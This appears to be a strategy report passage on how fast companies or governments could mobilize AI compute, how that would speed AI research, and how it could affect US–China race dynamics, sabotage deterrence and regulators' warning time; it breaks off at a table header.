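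For a company, the low bound is based on a leading developer that keeps serving its customers. It has about 15% of the world's operating compute and uses half of that for research. As its total share rises toward 20%, its research share reaches about 10% of the world's compute. The high bound is based on Google, assuming it still owns a quarter of the world's compute and puts all of it on one effort. To reach the high figures for a year and three years, Google would then have to get half of all new chips every year. Half of the new chips in 2027 could cost around $1 trillion, so this would require investors who were convinced that the race was nearly won.

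The high bound for the United States assumes a clear emergency and cooperative companies. In the first month, the government might get the leading developer's chips and a few blocks of cloud capacity. Within a year, it could direct five sixths of the country's compute, leaving the rest for hospitals, banks and other users it could not cut off. After that, it could raise its share a little by keeping more American-designed chips at home. The low bound assumes that the government takes 20 months to decide, as it did in 1940 and 1941, and that companies then resist for another six months. In that case, the government would have no compute after a year, and after three years it would have perhaps as much as one leading developer has.

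For China, the high bound assumes that Beijing quickly takes half of the country's compute, has nearly all of it within a year and can still import chips. Its figure of 15% after three years is generous, because Europe 2031 projects about that share of the world's AI compute for China by 2031 but measures compute by electrical power. Chinese chips need more power for the same work, so China's share today is 11.5% by power and only about 5% in H100e, based on who owns the chips. The low bound assumes that imports and smuggling stop. China would then depend on Huawei, whose 2026 output is less than 3% of the world's new compute, and its share would fall even though the state controlled every chip.

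Each cell also names the lag that matters most for where in the range the actor ends up.

| Actor | After a month | After a year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company | 8–25% (decision lag) | 10–40% (build lag) | 10–50% (build lag) |
| US government | 0–20% (decision lag) | 0–60% (decision lag) | 20–70% (decision lag) |
| Chinese government | 0–5% (transfer lag) | 4–10% (build lag) | 2–15% (build lag) |

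## Would a sudden gain in compute speed up AI progress?

Quadrupling a developer's compute would probably speed up its research less than fourfold, by a factor of about 1.4 to 2 under plausible assumptions. Much of that gain would fade as further improvements became harder to find. The gain could be larger and last longer if AI systems took over the research, because the extra chips would then run the AI researchers as well as their experiments.

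Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Most arguments for a fast takeoff rely on a loop in which AI helps to develop better AI. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits this loop into three stages: better models do more research work, which adds to the total research effort, which produces better models. Developers need chips throughout the loop to run AI researchers, test their ideas and train the next model.

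AI systems already do some of the work of developing AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work.

### How much faster research would go

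A simple rule links compute to research speed:

Gain in research speed = (gain in compute)^a

The exponent a represents the returns to compute. Extra compute speeds up research proportionally if a is 1 and not at all if a is 0. The table applies the rule to some of the compute gains OpenAI could have made through conversion and consolidation at the end of 2025.

| Gain in compute | Research speed if a = 0.25 | Research speed if a = 0.5 |
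|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold (OpenAI moves most of its inference chips to research) | 1.16× | 1.34× |
| 3.5-fold (the five largest developers merge) | 1.37× | 1.87× |
| 4-fold | 1.41× | 2× |
| 6.5-fold (nearly all American compute joins one project) | 1.60× | 2.55× |

One reason to expect *a* to be below 1 is that research also needs people, and mobilizing chips does not supply them. Another is that research teams working in parallel often repeat each other's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes a "stepping-on-toes" parameter to account for this duplication.

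Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a fuller equation:

Rate of improvement in algorithms = θ × A^φ × F(K, L)^λ

A is the quality of the algorithms, K is research compute, L is research labor and θ is a constant. F combines compute and labor into total research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if parallel work overlaps. The exponent φ is below 1 if each further percentage improvement is harder to find than the last. In the simplest version, F equals K^γ × L^(1 − γ), where γ is the weight of compute in research, and a equals γ × λ. If γ and λ are both 0.5, a is 0.25. Whitfill and Wu did not estimate λ, so values of a such as 0.25 and 0.5 are only illustrative.

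### A jump or faster growth

A one-time jump in compute gives a developer a lead but does not usually make progress permanently faster. Suppose a developer's algorithms double in efficiency every year and φ is 0, so a 10% improvement takes twice as much work once efficiency has doubled. Suppose also that a is 0.5, so quadrupling compute initially doubles the speed of research. If the developer suddenly gets four times its expected compute, it will be about seven months ahead of where it would have been after one year, and about ten months ahead after two. The lead never exceeds one year because the developer reaches the harder problems sooner. For progress to stay faster, the developer's compute would have to grow faster every year than it otherwise would, which the supply of chips makes difficult.

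More compute also allows a larger training run straight away, without any new ideas, but this too is a one-time gain. Forecasts for 2026 had OpenAI's compute roughly quadrupling through normal expansion, so a sudden fourfold jump brings forward about a year of growth at that pace.

A sudden jump in AI capabilities can come with faster progress afterward. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, raised scores immediately when they appeared in 2024. Progress was then two to three times as fast as before on three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*. The fourth measure, which showed no acceleration, tests models on unusual coding problems with only five attempts and no outside tools, which developers had not been training them for.

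If each improvement in AI makes the next one sufficiently easier to get, an actor that starts a few months early could extend its lead instead of just keeping it. Whether that can happen with a fixed number of chips depends largely on how well research labor can replace compute.

### Can labor replace compute?

Additional researchers, human or artificial, can get more from the same chips by choosing experiments carefully and testing ideas on small models first. But they eventually have to test ideas at full scale, which takes compute. Economists describe this trade-off with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that minimizes its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. If σ is above 1, compute and labor are substitutes, so plenty of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements,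 and the scarcer one limits research.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, from the staff, wages and compute of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they measured raw compute, they got 2.58, which makes labor a good substitute. When they instead measured how many experiments near the size of a leading model a company could run, they got −0.10. Their model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that labor cannot replace these experiments at all.

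Both results come from the same trends. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, and companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as one would expect if the two are substitutes. But leading models grew so quickly that a full-size experiment became more expensive relative to researchers. When companies spend a growing share of their money on something that is getting more expensive, they probably have no good substitute for it.

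The difference matters a lot. Suppose that AI supplies 100 times as much research labor while compute stays fixed, and that compute and labor start out equally important (γ = 0.5).

| Elasticity | Where it comes from | Total research effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | Raw compute | 35× |
| 0.89 | Raw compute, with a different calculation of its price | 7× |
| 0 | Near-frontier experiments | 1× |

The middle row comes from one of Whitfill and Wu's checks. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but a σ of 0.89 makes the inputs complements instead of substitutes. With compute fixed, their model allows an explosive improvement in algorithms if σ and φ + λ are both above 1. If σ is below 1, φ itself must exceed 1. They find φ above 1 fairly implausible, since human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI. In practice, a σ of 0.89 might not constrain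 an actor much for a long time, because the model's upper limit on research effort would still be roughly 300 times the starting level.

The data are also thin, with only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. But Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI that year show experiments taking more compute than final training runs. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but Whitfill and Wu warn that if it changed over the years, the second estimate "could be badly wrong".

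#### What this means for consolidation

Suppose AI has replaced human researchers, and an actor quadruples its chips and divides them among the same uses as before. If raw compute is the right measure, the actor gets four times the AI labor and four times the compute for experiments, so its research effort quadruples. With λ at 0.5, research goes twice as fast. With a fixed number of human researchers, the same gain would have made research only 1.4 times as fast. But if σ is as high as 2.58, a developer with fewer chips could make up some of the difference with better software, because more efficient models let the same chips do more research.

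If near-frontier experiments are the right measure, the result depends on how the actor uses its new chips. If it also makes its training runs four times as large, it can run no more full-size experiments than before, so it gets a bigger model but finds better algorithms no faster. If it keeps its training runs at the old size, it can run four times as many experiments and gets the full speedup. Under this measure, AI researchers could not replace missing experiments, so gathering chips would be one of the few ways to speed up research.

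*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats human labor and three uses of compute (running experiments, running models and training) as separate possible bottlenecks. An actor with one large pool of chips could move them to whichever use was the bottleneck, which a developer with contracts for fixed blocks of inference capacity can't easily do.

### A rush of investment

In a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Davidson built a model of takeoff in which compute plays the central role. He measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. The model tracks how much effective compute goes into the largest training run:

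Effective compute = quality of software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation, though he thinks anything from 10 times to 100 million times is possible.

In Davidson's model, companies and governments "wake up" to what AI can do when it can perform 6% of tasks. After that, the share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a limit, and global spending on chips doubles every three years. Davidson based the spending rate partly on how fast countries expanded munitions production in wartime.

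In a simple version of the model, where AI doesn't help with research, crossing the gap takes about eight years. In the full model, which includes that help, it takes five years with Davidson's best-guess inputs. When he draws the inputs at random from plausible ranges, the median is about three years, and a tenth of the runs take less than ten months. In most of the very fast runs, the gap is small and the largest training run initially uses few of the world's chips, so a rapid increase in spending can close much of the gap.

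A mobilization would shorten this rush. If one actor's fraction of the world's chips triples each year, a fourfold increase takes about 15 months. Consolidation might achieve it in a few months, saving about a year. But on the logarithmic scale that Davidson uses, four times the compute would cover only about 15% of a 10,000-fold gap, compared with 60% of a tenfold gap.

Part of the surge has probably happened already. Companies are spending close to $1 trillion a year on AI chips and data centers, and growth has been far faster than a doubling every three years. Davidson expected the surge to begin once AI's importance was recognized, but a government that recognized it now would be joining a surge already under way.

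### The hardware overhang

A hardware overhang is existing computing capacity that new software can exploit at once. If developers discover how to build a very capable model when the world already has many chips, they can run many copies without waiting for more chips to be made. Suppose each copy of a model that does AI research needs 10 H100e. A developer with a million H100e could start 100,000 copies on the first day, and an actor that had gathered 10 million could start a million. The million copies would do less than ten times as much useful research as the 100,000, because much of their work would overlap.

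An overhang therefore makes takeoff faster. An actor that gathers chips before the new software exists makes some progress early, but uses up some of the overhang and has fewer chips left to add when the software arrives. An actor that waits for the software and then gathers chips within weeks would produce a more sudden jump.

The present overhang looks large. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each to train, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). About 15,000 H100e running at 40% of their peak speed could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days. A developer with a million H100e could do almost 70 such runs at once.

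This is also some evidence against the more pessimistic of Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. If a full-size run needs only about 1.5% of a developer's chips, the developer can run many near-frontier experiments. But McCandlish described one company's released models, and unreleased ones may be much larger.

### What happened in 2026

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms had accounted for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Extra chips could still speed up progress, because developers find better algorithms by running experiments. Anthropic spends most of its compute on research and development, and Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. His account is consistent with extra chips helping mainly by allowing more experiments, and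 secondarily by allowing bigger training runs.

Some of what looks like algorithmic progress may also depend on larger training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that barely help a small model but greatly reduce the compute a large one needs. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which draws on a public contest to train small models quickly, puts algorithmic progress at about 1.6-fold a year when model size and training data stay fixed, which is lower than some earlier estimates. Davidson thinks scale matters little for his main question, whether AI could cause an intelligence explosion without more compute, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, and training runs don't grow much in that time. He asks the companies to publish the data that would settle whether this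 is right.

#### A doubling at Anthropic

METR, an independent group that evaluates advanced AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Davidson notes that Anthropic's training compute did not grow any faster over the same period, and that METR's best guess was that AI's help with research caused most of the change. He takes this as evidence against the extreme view that extra research labor is almost useless unless compute grows faster too. He still finds it plausible that compute will limit the speedup to several times today's pace.

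The blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, that Anthropic may have adopted large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's did not do so until late 2025. Nobody credited AI assistants for OpenAI's doubling, because they were not yet good enough to help much.

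Even if nostalgebraist is right, Davidson's argument can still hold. If progress sped up without much extra labor from AI, the same research effort must have produced more than Davidson expected, unless some other input, such as hiring or compute for experiments, rose faster. That exception matters here because Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. Experiments could have surged even if training compute grew steadily.

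#### The faster fall in pretraining loss

Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text before its developer trains it for particular tasks, so lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of this loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR by Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fits two straight lines to the data, which cover 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

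*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the sudden fall had a more ordinary cause than AI speeding up research considerably. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Once it solved the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated ideas using chips it already had. On this account, the fall is a small real example of a hardware overhang. It also suggests that a mobilized actor would gain most if its researchers had many good ideas that they had lacked the compute to try.

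The fall in loss may also overstate the progress that users would notice. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR has pointed out that broader measures of capability did not break from their trends at the same time. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers.

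None of these episodes gives a value for a. To estimate it, researchers would need to compare similar developers whose compute changed by different amounts for reasons unrelated to their research, and no such comparison is public. A value near zero looks unlikely, since developers that compete fiercely for money and customers still give so many chips to research. It is harder to tell from this evidence whether 0.25 or 0.5 is closer to the true value.

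#### Delays that chips do not remove

Some research steps have to happen in sequence. Each update in a training run starts from the result of the previous one, so beyond a certain point extra chips barely shorten the run. Outside estimates that gw cites put the largest runs at three to four months. Researchers also have to read the results, decide what to try next and test a finished model before they rely on it.

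The effect is easy to calculate. If a fraction s of a project's time does not shrink with more chips, and compute grows k-fold, then:

Speedup = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ k)

If 30 days of a 90-day project cannot be shortened, s is one third. Four times the compute would cut the other 60 days to 15, so the project would take 45 days. Even unlimited compute would leave 30 days, making the project at most three times as fast.

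AI systems working as researchers would shorten some of these waits, since they read results quickly and work at night, but training runs would still take time. An actor that gathered a quarter of the world's compute in a month might get thousands of extra small experiments within weeks, but it would probably wait at least another three months for a model trained at the larger scale.

### The slower loop through robots and factories

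AI could also speed up its own development by expanding the supply of chips and electricity. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research group calls a rough note, describes a loop in which robots build factories that build more robots. According to the note, this loop would probably start after the loop in AI research, because work on a computer is easier to automate than physical work. It would also run more slowly, because a developer can copy a new model millions of times as soon as training ends, while making millions of robots takes years.

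Forethought divides the process into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. Better instructions might double each worker's output, better management might triple each firm's output, and people who had lost office jobs could double the manual workforce. Together these would raise physical output about tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and can collectively build more robots. In the third, very small machines build things far faster than today's factories can.

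The second stage might begin with the number of robots doubling about once a year, whereas the most recent doubling took six years. Forethought estimates the one-year figure in two ways. American manufacturers produce goods each year worth about half of their physical capital, which implies a doubling time of two years, and running factories day and night under skilled AI direction might halve that. A $100,000 humanoid robot that did $240,000 worth of work a year would pay for itself in five months, but the cost of building new factories quickly would push the doubling time back toward a year or more. As robots became cheaper, their growth rate would then double after every one to five doublings in their number.

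Both calculations assume that a dollar's worth of one machine is interchangeable with a dollar's worth of any other. Chip production is harder to expand than this assumption implies, because it depends on a few specialized suppliers and on factories that take years to build. TSMC is presumably already one of the best-run manufacturers in the world, so it has less to gain from AI management than an average firm. Production of data centers, gas turbines and transformers looks easier to speed up, because ordinary construction work and long queues account for more of the delays.

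Even if the number of robots doubled every year, it would grow more slowly than AI compute, which has recently been doubling about every nine months. The industrial loop would matter more in a mobilization lasting many years, after AI companies had taken the last wafers from phones and computers and further growth depended on building new factories.

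## How would fast mobilization change a race?

When two AI developers are almost level, each has a reason to cut safety work, because the one that stops to test its system may lose. A mobilization could give one of them a wide lead, which might allow it time to be careful. It could also push the rival to act before that lead opens. The outcome depends largely on how long the mobilization takes compared with the rival's response.

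### A model of racing and caution

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) contains the best-known model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, the result is a disaster for everyone.

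A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that all the teams know one another's capabilities and that the best team is ahead of the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team has to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ to win. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to it, while losing is worth s × (1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety only until these two values are equal:

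Leader's safety = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the risk of disaster is 80%. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the risk rises to 90%.

The table uses the model's formulas for the average risk of disaster, with enmity set to 1 and µ set to 2. A µ of 2 means that capability can matter up to twice as much as skipping all precautions.

| Number of teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
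|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

The race is safer here with fewer teams, so Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge. More information makes the race more dangerous, partly because a leader that sees a strong competitor close behind takes fewer precautions.

That second result may not hold when developers can keep adjusting their speed. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that can pause, race or choose any speed in between at every moment. The firms are more likely to hold back if safety research advances quickly or if they care more about the future. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), hidden capabilities make such restraint harder to sustain. A secret ability to mobilize compute would probably have the same effect, since neither firm could be sure the other would stay slow.

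### What sudden extra compute does to the model

The 2013 model holds each team's capability fixed, but letting extra compute raise it is an easy way to add a mobilization. If a leader that is 0.2 ahead gains 0.5, its lead grows to 0.7 and the risk falls from 80% to 30%. If only the second team gains, by 0.1, the lead shrinks to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90%. If both gain the same amount, the risk doesn't change, although both have spent a great deal of money.

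A mobilization could also make the teams more hostile, which could cancel the safety benefit of a larger lead. Suppose enmity starts at 0.5 and the lead at 0.2, so the leader's safety is 0.4. If the mobilization doubles both enmity and the lead, safety stays at 0.4.

The team left behind may also become more reckless. In the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), falling behind led players to develop AI less safely. The paper also analyzes a simpler game in which each player is either always safe or always unsafe. If unsafe development has less than about a 51% chance of ending in ruin, the only stable outcome is for both players to be unsafe. Between 51% and 92%, it is also stable for both to be safe.

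### One national project

Within one country, consolidation would remove the leader's closest competitors. The best American developers are mainly racing one another, so a merged project could measure its lead against China instead. Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that developers may want to "spend some of our lead" on safety but can do so only if they coordinate. His example is delaying a training run by three months because the safety tests look ambiguous. A project with four times the compute could probably accept that delay, since after a year it might be about seven months ahead of its old schedule.

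The project might not use this time for safety. In the 2013 model, the race ends when the first AI is built, so a large lead is only useful for taking precautions. But a real government could use its lead to get even further ahead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

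The model also leaves out a drawback of merging. It counts only the winner's safety level, so it makes no difference whether anyone outside the winning team can spot its mistakes. With several developers, one company may discover an error in another's safety tests when it tries something similar. A single project would probably use the same methods on all its chips, and a spy who stole its best AI model would have the best one in the country. Whoever ran the project would also have enormous power. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call a race to superintelligence self-defeating for related reasons. According to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*, they argue that such a race would raise the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of AI, and would undermine liberal democracy.

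The case for consolidation is strongest if the foreign rival is far behind and doesn't feel threatened. The second condition is hard to meet, because the rival would see its main competitor gathering more compute than ordinary business requires.

### The mobilizations of July 1914

The classic example of a mobilization that alarmed rivals is the start of the First World War. European armies had to call up millions of reservists and take them to the front by train, following timetables prepared years in advance. Germany expected to fight France and Russia at the same time, and planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia finished its slower mobilization. Every day that Russia mobilized and Germany waited made this plan less likely to work.

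Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on July 28. The next day Tsar Nicholas II of Russia approved a general mobilization, then canceled it that evening after a telegram from the German emperor, Wilhelm II. Nicholas wanted to mobilize only against Austria-Hungary, but his generals warned that a partial mobilization would disrupt a full one. He ordered the full mobilization on July 30. Germany gave Russia 12 hours to stop and declared war on August 1. That day Wilhelm briefly hoped to keep France out of the war and asked to send the whole army east. His chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, told him that nobody could improvise such a change.

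Historians disagree about whether the timetables caused the war. A. J. P. Taylor argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that they trapped leaders who had not wanted a general war. Fritz Fischer put most of the blame on German leaders, who he believed were willing to risk a European war to gain power. Marc Trachtenberg argued in 1990 that Russian and German leaders had not lost control, because they understood that a Russian general mobilization would almost certainly mean war. Even Moltke's claim is in doubt, because the head of the German army's railway section later wrote that he could have moved most of the army east.

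The 1914 mobilization timetables seem to have left diplomats very little time, but it is less certain that they caused the war on their own. Germany's plan sent troops into Belgium within days, whereas compute would take months to mobilize and gathering it doesn't require invading anyone. But a rival could face the same pressure to act while it still can. The tsar's problem is also relevant, because a government that could mobilize a tenth of its compute and then pause would have more room to negotiate than one whose only plan was to take everything.

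### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a way to make this pressure less dangerous, called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). If a state tried to dominate the others by building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything), its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start with cyberattacks that quietly spoil training runs and could go as far as destroying data centers. A state that expected sabotage would have less reason to try.

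MAIM relies on striking first, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Its name recalls mutual assured destruction, but that is the idea that nuclear powers don't attack one another because each could retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to treat fully automated AI research as a line that nobody may cross unchallenged, and to agree on inspections and a series of gradually stronger responses. They argue that states will be tempted to sabotage one another anyway, so it is better to have rules.

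Critics doubt that the threat is credible. Mazarr, a RAND political scientist, argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that large data centers are difficult to hide underground and that most AI companies have weak security. A mobilized project spread over a hundred data centers would be hard to destroy with missiles, but if the centers all ran the same software, one cyberattack might disable many of them.

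Another objection is that nobody would know when to strike, because AI improves in many small steps, whereas a nuclear attack is obvious. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that vague threats can still deter. American generals have said they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested exactly where the limit is.

States could also misread what they see. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of American officials who notice China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a sprint to superintelligence. Or they could miss a new algorithm that needs few chips. Mazarr fears a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which both sides watch each other obsessively and often guess wrong.

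The two camps give opposite advice about protecting data centers. Mazarr would hide, disperse and defend them so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also want a more resilient AI industry. But Hendrycks and Khoja worry that rivals would see heavy protection as preparation for a bid for dominance. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became nearly immune to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would be left to stop them.

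Mazarr's approach is more convincing if AI advances gradually, because a state that can survive a rival's temporary lead has no need to attack. It offers less protection if a few months' lead could be decisive.

### A two-player example

Suppose a leader needs four months to mobilize its compute and three more to train a decisive model. Its rival needs two months to notice, one to decide what to do and two to carry out an act of sabotage. The time the rival has to spare is:

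Spare time = (mobilization time + training time) − (time to notice + time to decide + time to act)

That is 7 − 5, or two months. If the leader could mobilize in one month, it would be 4 − 5, or minus one month, so a rival that waited until it noticed something would be a month too late.

The difference can change what a cautious rival does. Suppose losing the race would be a loss of 100 for the rival, and sabotage would bring retaliation that amounts to a loss of 40. Sabotage works four times out of five. The rival sees suspicious activity and assigns a probability p to it being a real bid for dominance.

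| Rival's choice | Expected cost | Cost if p is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 × p | 60 |
| Strike now | 40 + 20 × p | 52 |
| Wait for proof, then strike only if the bid is real | 60 × p | 36 |

Unless the rival is already certain whether the project is a threat, its best choice is to wait, but it can do that only if it has time. If it doesn't, striking is the better choice when the probability p that the project is a threat is above 50%. At 60%, there is a 40% chance that the rival attacks a project that was never a threat.

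These numbers are invented, and real intelligence rarely provides proof. But the example shows why mobilizing faster could also be more dangerous for the leader. A leader that expects a strike has a reason to hide its work and hurry, which leaves the rival even less time. The rival could gain time by preparing its cyberattacks in advance, but the leader might regard malware in its data centers as the first attack.

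RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the contest between the United States and China as a series of games and finds that the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the contest less stable. When the games include risks that both countries share, such as losing control of AI, conditions for cooperation can emerge.

### The United States and China

In a clear emergency with cooperative companies, the US government might take control of a large amount of compute in one to four months. With three months of training, it would finish in four to seven months. If China needed five months to respond, as the rival does in the example, its response could come between one month after the US finished and two months before.

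China could mobilize its own compute about as quickly, but after a year even a successful Chinese effort would have about 10% of the world's compute, against as much as 60% for an American one. If research speed grows with the square root of compute, the American project would work about 2.4 times as fast at those shares. China's better options would be to steal American models, sabotage the American project or threaten the supply of chips from Taiwan. A stolen model would help, but China would have fewer chips to run it on.

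The United States would have much less reason to panic about a Chinese mobilization. A project with 10% of the world's compute would probably be smaller than OpenAI alone is now, so American officials could wait and find out more. An American mobilization is therefore more likely to provoke a preemptive attack, although American officials might still overestimate a secretive Chinese project.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* estimates a chance of about 25% that China would stop an American bid for superintelligence. This estimate multiplies three probabilities. The first is a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States got there alone. If so, there is a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war.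 These are one researcher's judgments, but separating them makes it easier to see where people disagree. Someone who thinks nuclear weapons would protect China even from superintelligence should lower the first number, and probably the second.

China may see the contest differently, since Mazarr reports that most Chinese experts expect gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Lawfare has published a similar argument that the race has no finish line, because new technologies spread quickly and a temporary lead brings little benefit. A sudden American mobilization could undermine the gradual view in Beijing, since it would suggest that officials with access to the best models expected a decisive breakthrough.

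### What war games have found

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of Intelligence Rising, a game in which players act as governments and AI companies. In many games, the companies split into an American and a Chinese bloc, and the losing side used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Companies assured governments that they took safety seriously but often neglected it internally. Players tried to collect compute, researchers and data, and theft of models or algorithms was among the most common events.

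Several patterns complicate the idea of a single winner. Teams often reached transformative AI at the same time. Cooperation usually came only when governments imposed it, through partnerships with companies or nationalization, which is some support for consolidation. But deception was common even when players had agreed to slow down. Disrupting the chip supply slowed AI without stopping it and made the world less stable.

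TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris, with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers, in which an attempt to hold back a rival backfired. The American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator responded by raising the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan.

That was the moderator's judgment, so it can't show how Beijing would really react. Three facilitators drew the findings from the 43 games by looking back on sessions they had run themselves, and the rules assumed a race to transformative AI. The findings are more useful for identifying moves that planners might overlook than for estimating how likely those moves are.

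The response to an act of sabotage could depend on who is blamed for it. In a separate exercise, RAND's *Infinite Potential*, players advised the US president after a global cyberattack by AI agents. They wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or an AI acting on its own. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, but a government might retaliate against the wrong country.

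## How much warning would overseers get?

Regulators, legislators and courts, like a foreign rival, would need time to respond to a mobilization. Their warning time runs from its first detectable sign until it has a decisive effect. Building a data center can give them more than a year of warning. A company that moves its own chips from serving customers to research might give them none, and the reporting laws of late 2026 mostly cover accidents.

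### What each route shows, and to whom

Construction is the hardest route to hide. A builder has to apply for permits, ask a utility for power or buy generators, and order chips months before they arrive. Anyone who buys satellite images can watch the cooling equipment go in. At Huawei's Horinger site, 20 months passed between the first land clearing and the first working AI building. Observers had only about four months' warning of Colossus 1, because xAI used an existing factory. An actor that took other buyers' places in the chip queue would avoid most of these signs, but the displaced buyers would find out when their deliveries slipped.

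Overseers could learn little about a data center's purpose by looking at the building. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon has a data center with about 200,000 H100e in Mississippi. An industry analyst believes that it serves Anthropic, but Epoch AI is not sure that Anthropic is the only user, even though nobody is trying to hide the site. The world's compute is also growing about 8% a month, so a few extra sites would look like ordinary expansion.

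A rental involves at least two companies, along with their lawyers and lenders. American securities rules generally require a listed company to disclose a major new contract within four business days, but a private company doesn't have to. Anthropic announced its deal for Colossus 1 less than a month before it expected to have the whole site. A government could classify an order for cloud companies to reserve their chips, but it could hardly stop thousands of displaced customers from talking.

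Because conversion happens inside one company, senior managers and the staff who assign chips to jobs would know at once. Outsiders would have to infer it from data that arrive late and don't measure how chips are used. Epoch AI's detailed estimates for the end of 2025 came out in September 2026, and those for OpenAI and Anthropic are based mainly on total electrical capacity. Nvidia's annual report adds only that one unnamed AI company's cloud purchases contributed a "meaningful amount" of Nvidia's revenue.

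If OpenAI raised research from 50% to 90% of its compute, its electrical capacity would stay the same, so this method would miss the change. Google could even increase DeepMind's total compute without outsiders detecting it. If Google had given DeepMind all its non-cloud AI compute at the end of 2025, the new total would still have fallen inside Epoch AI's 90% interval for what DeepMind already had.

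| Route | Who sees it first | Time from first sign to working chips |
|---|---|---|
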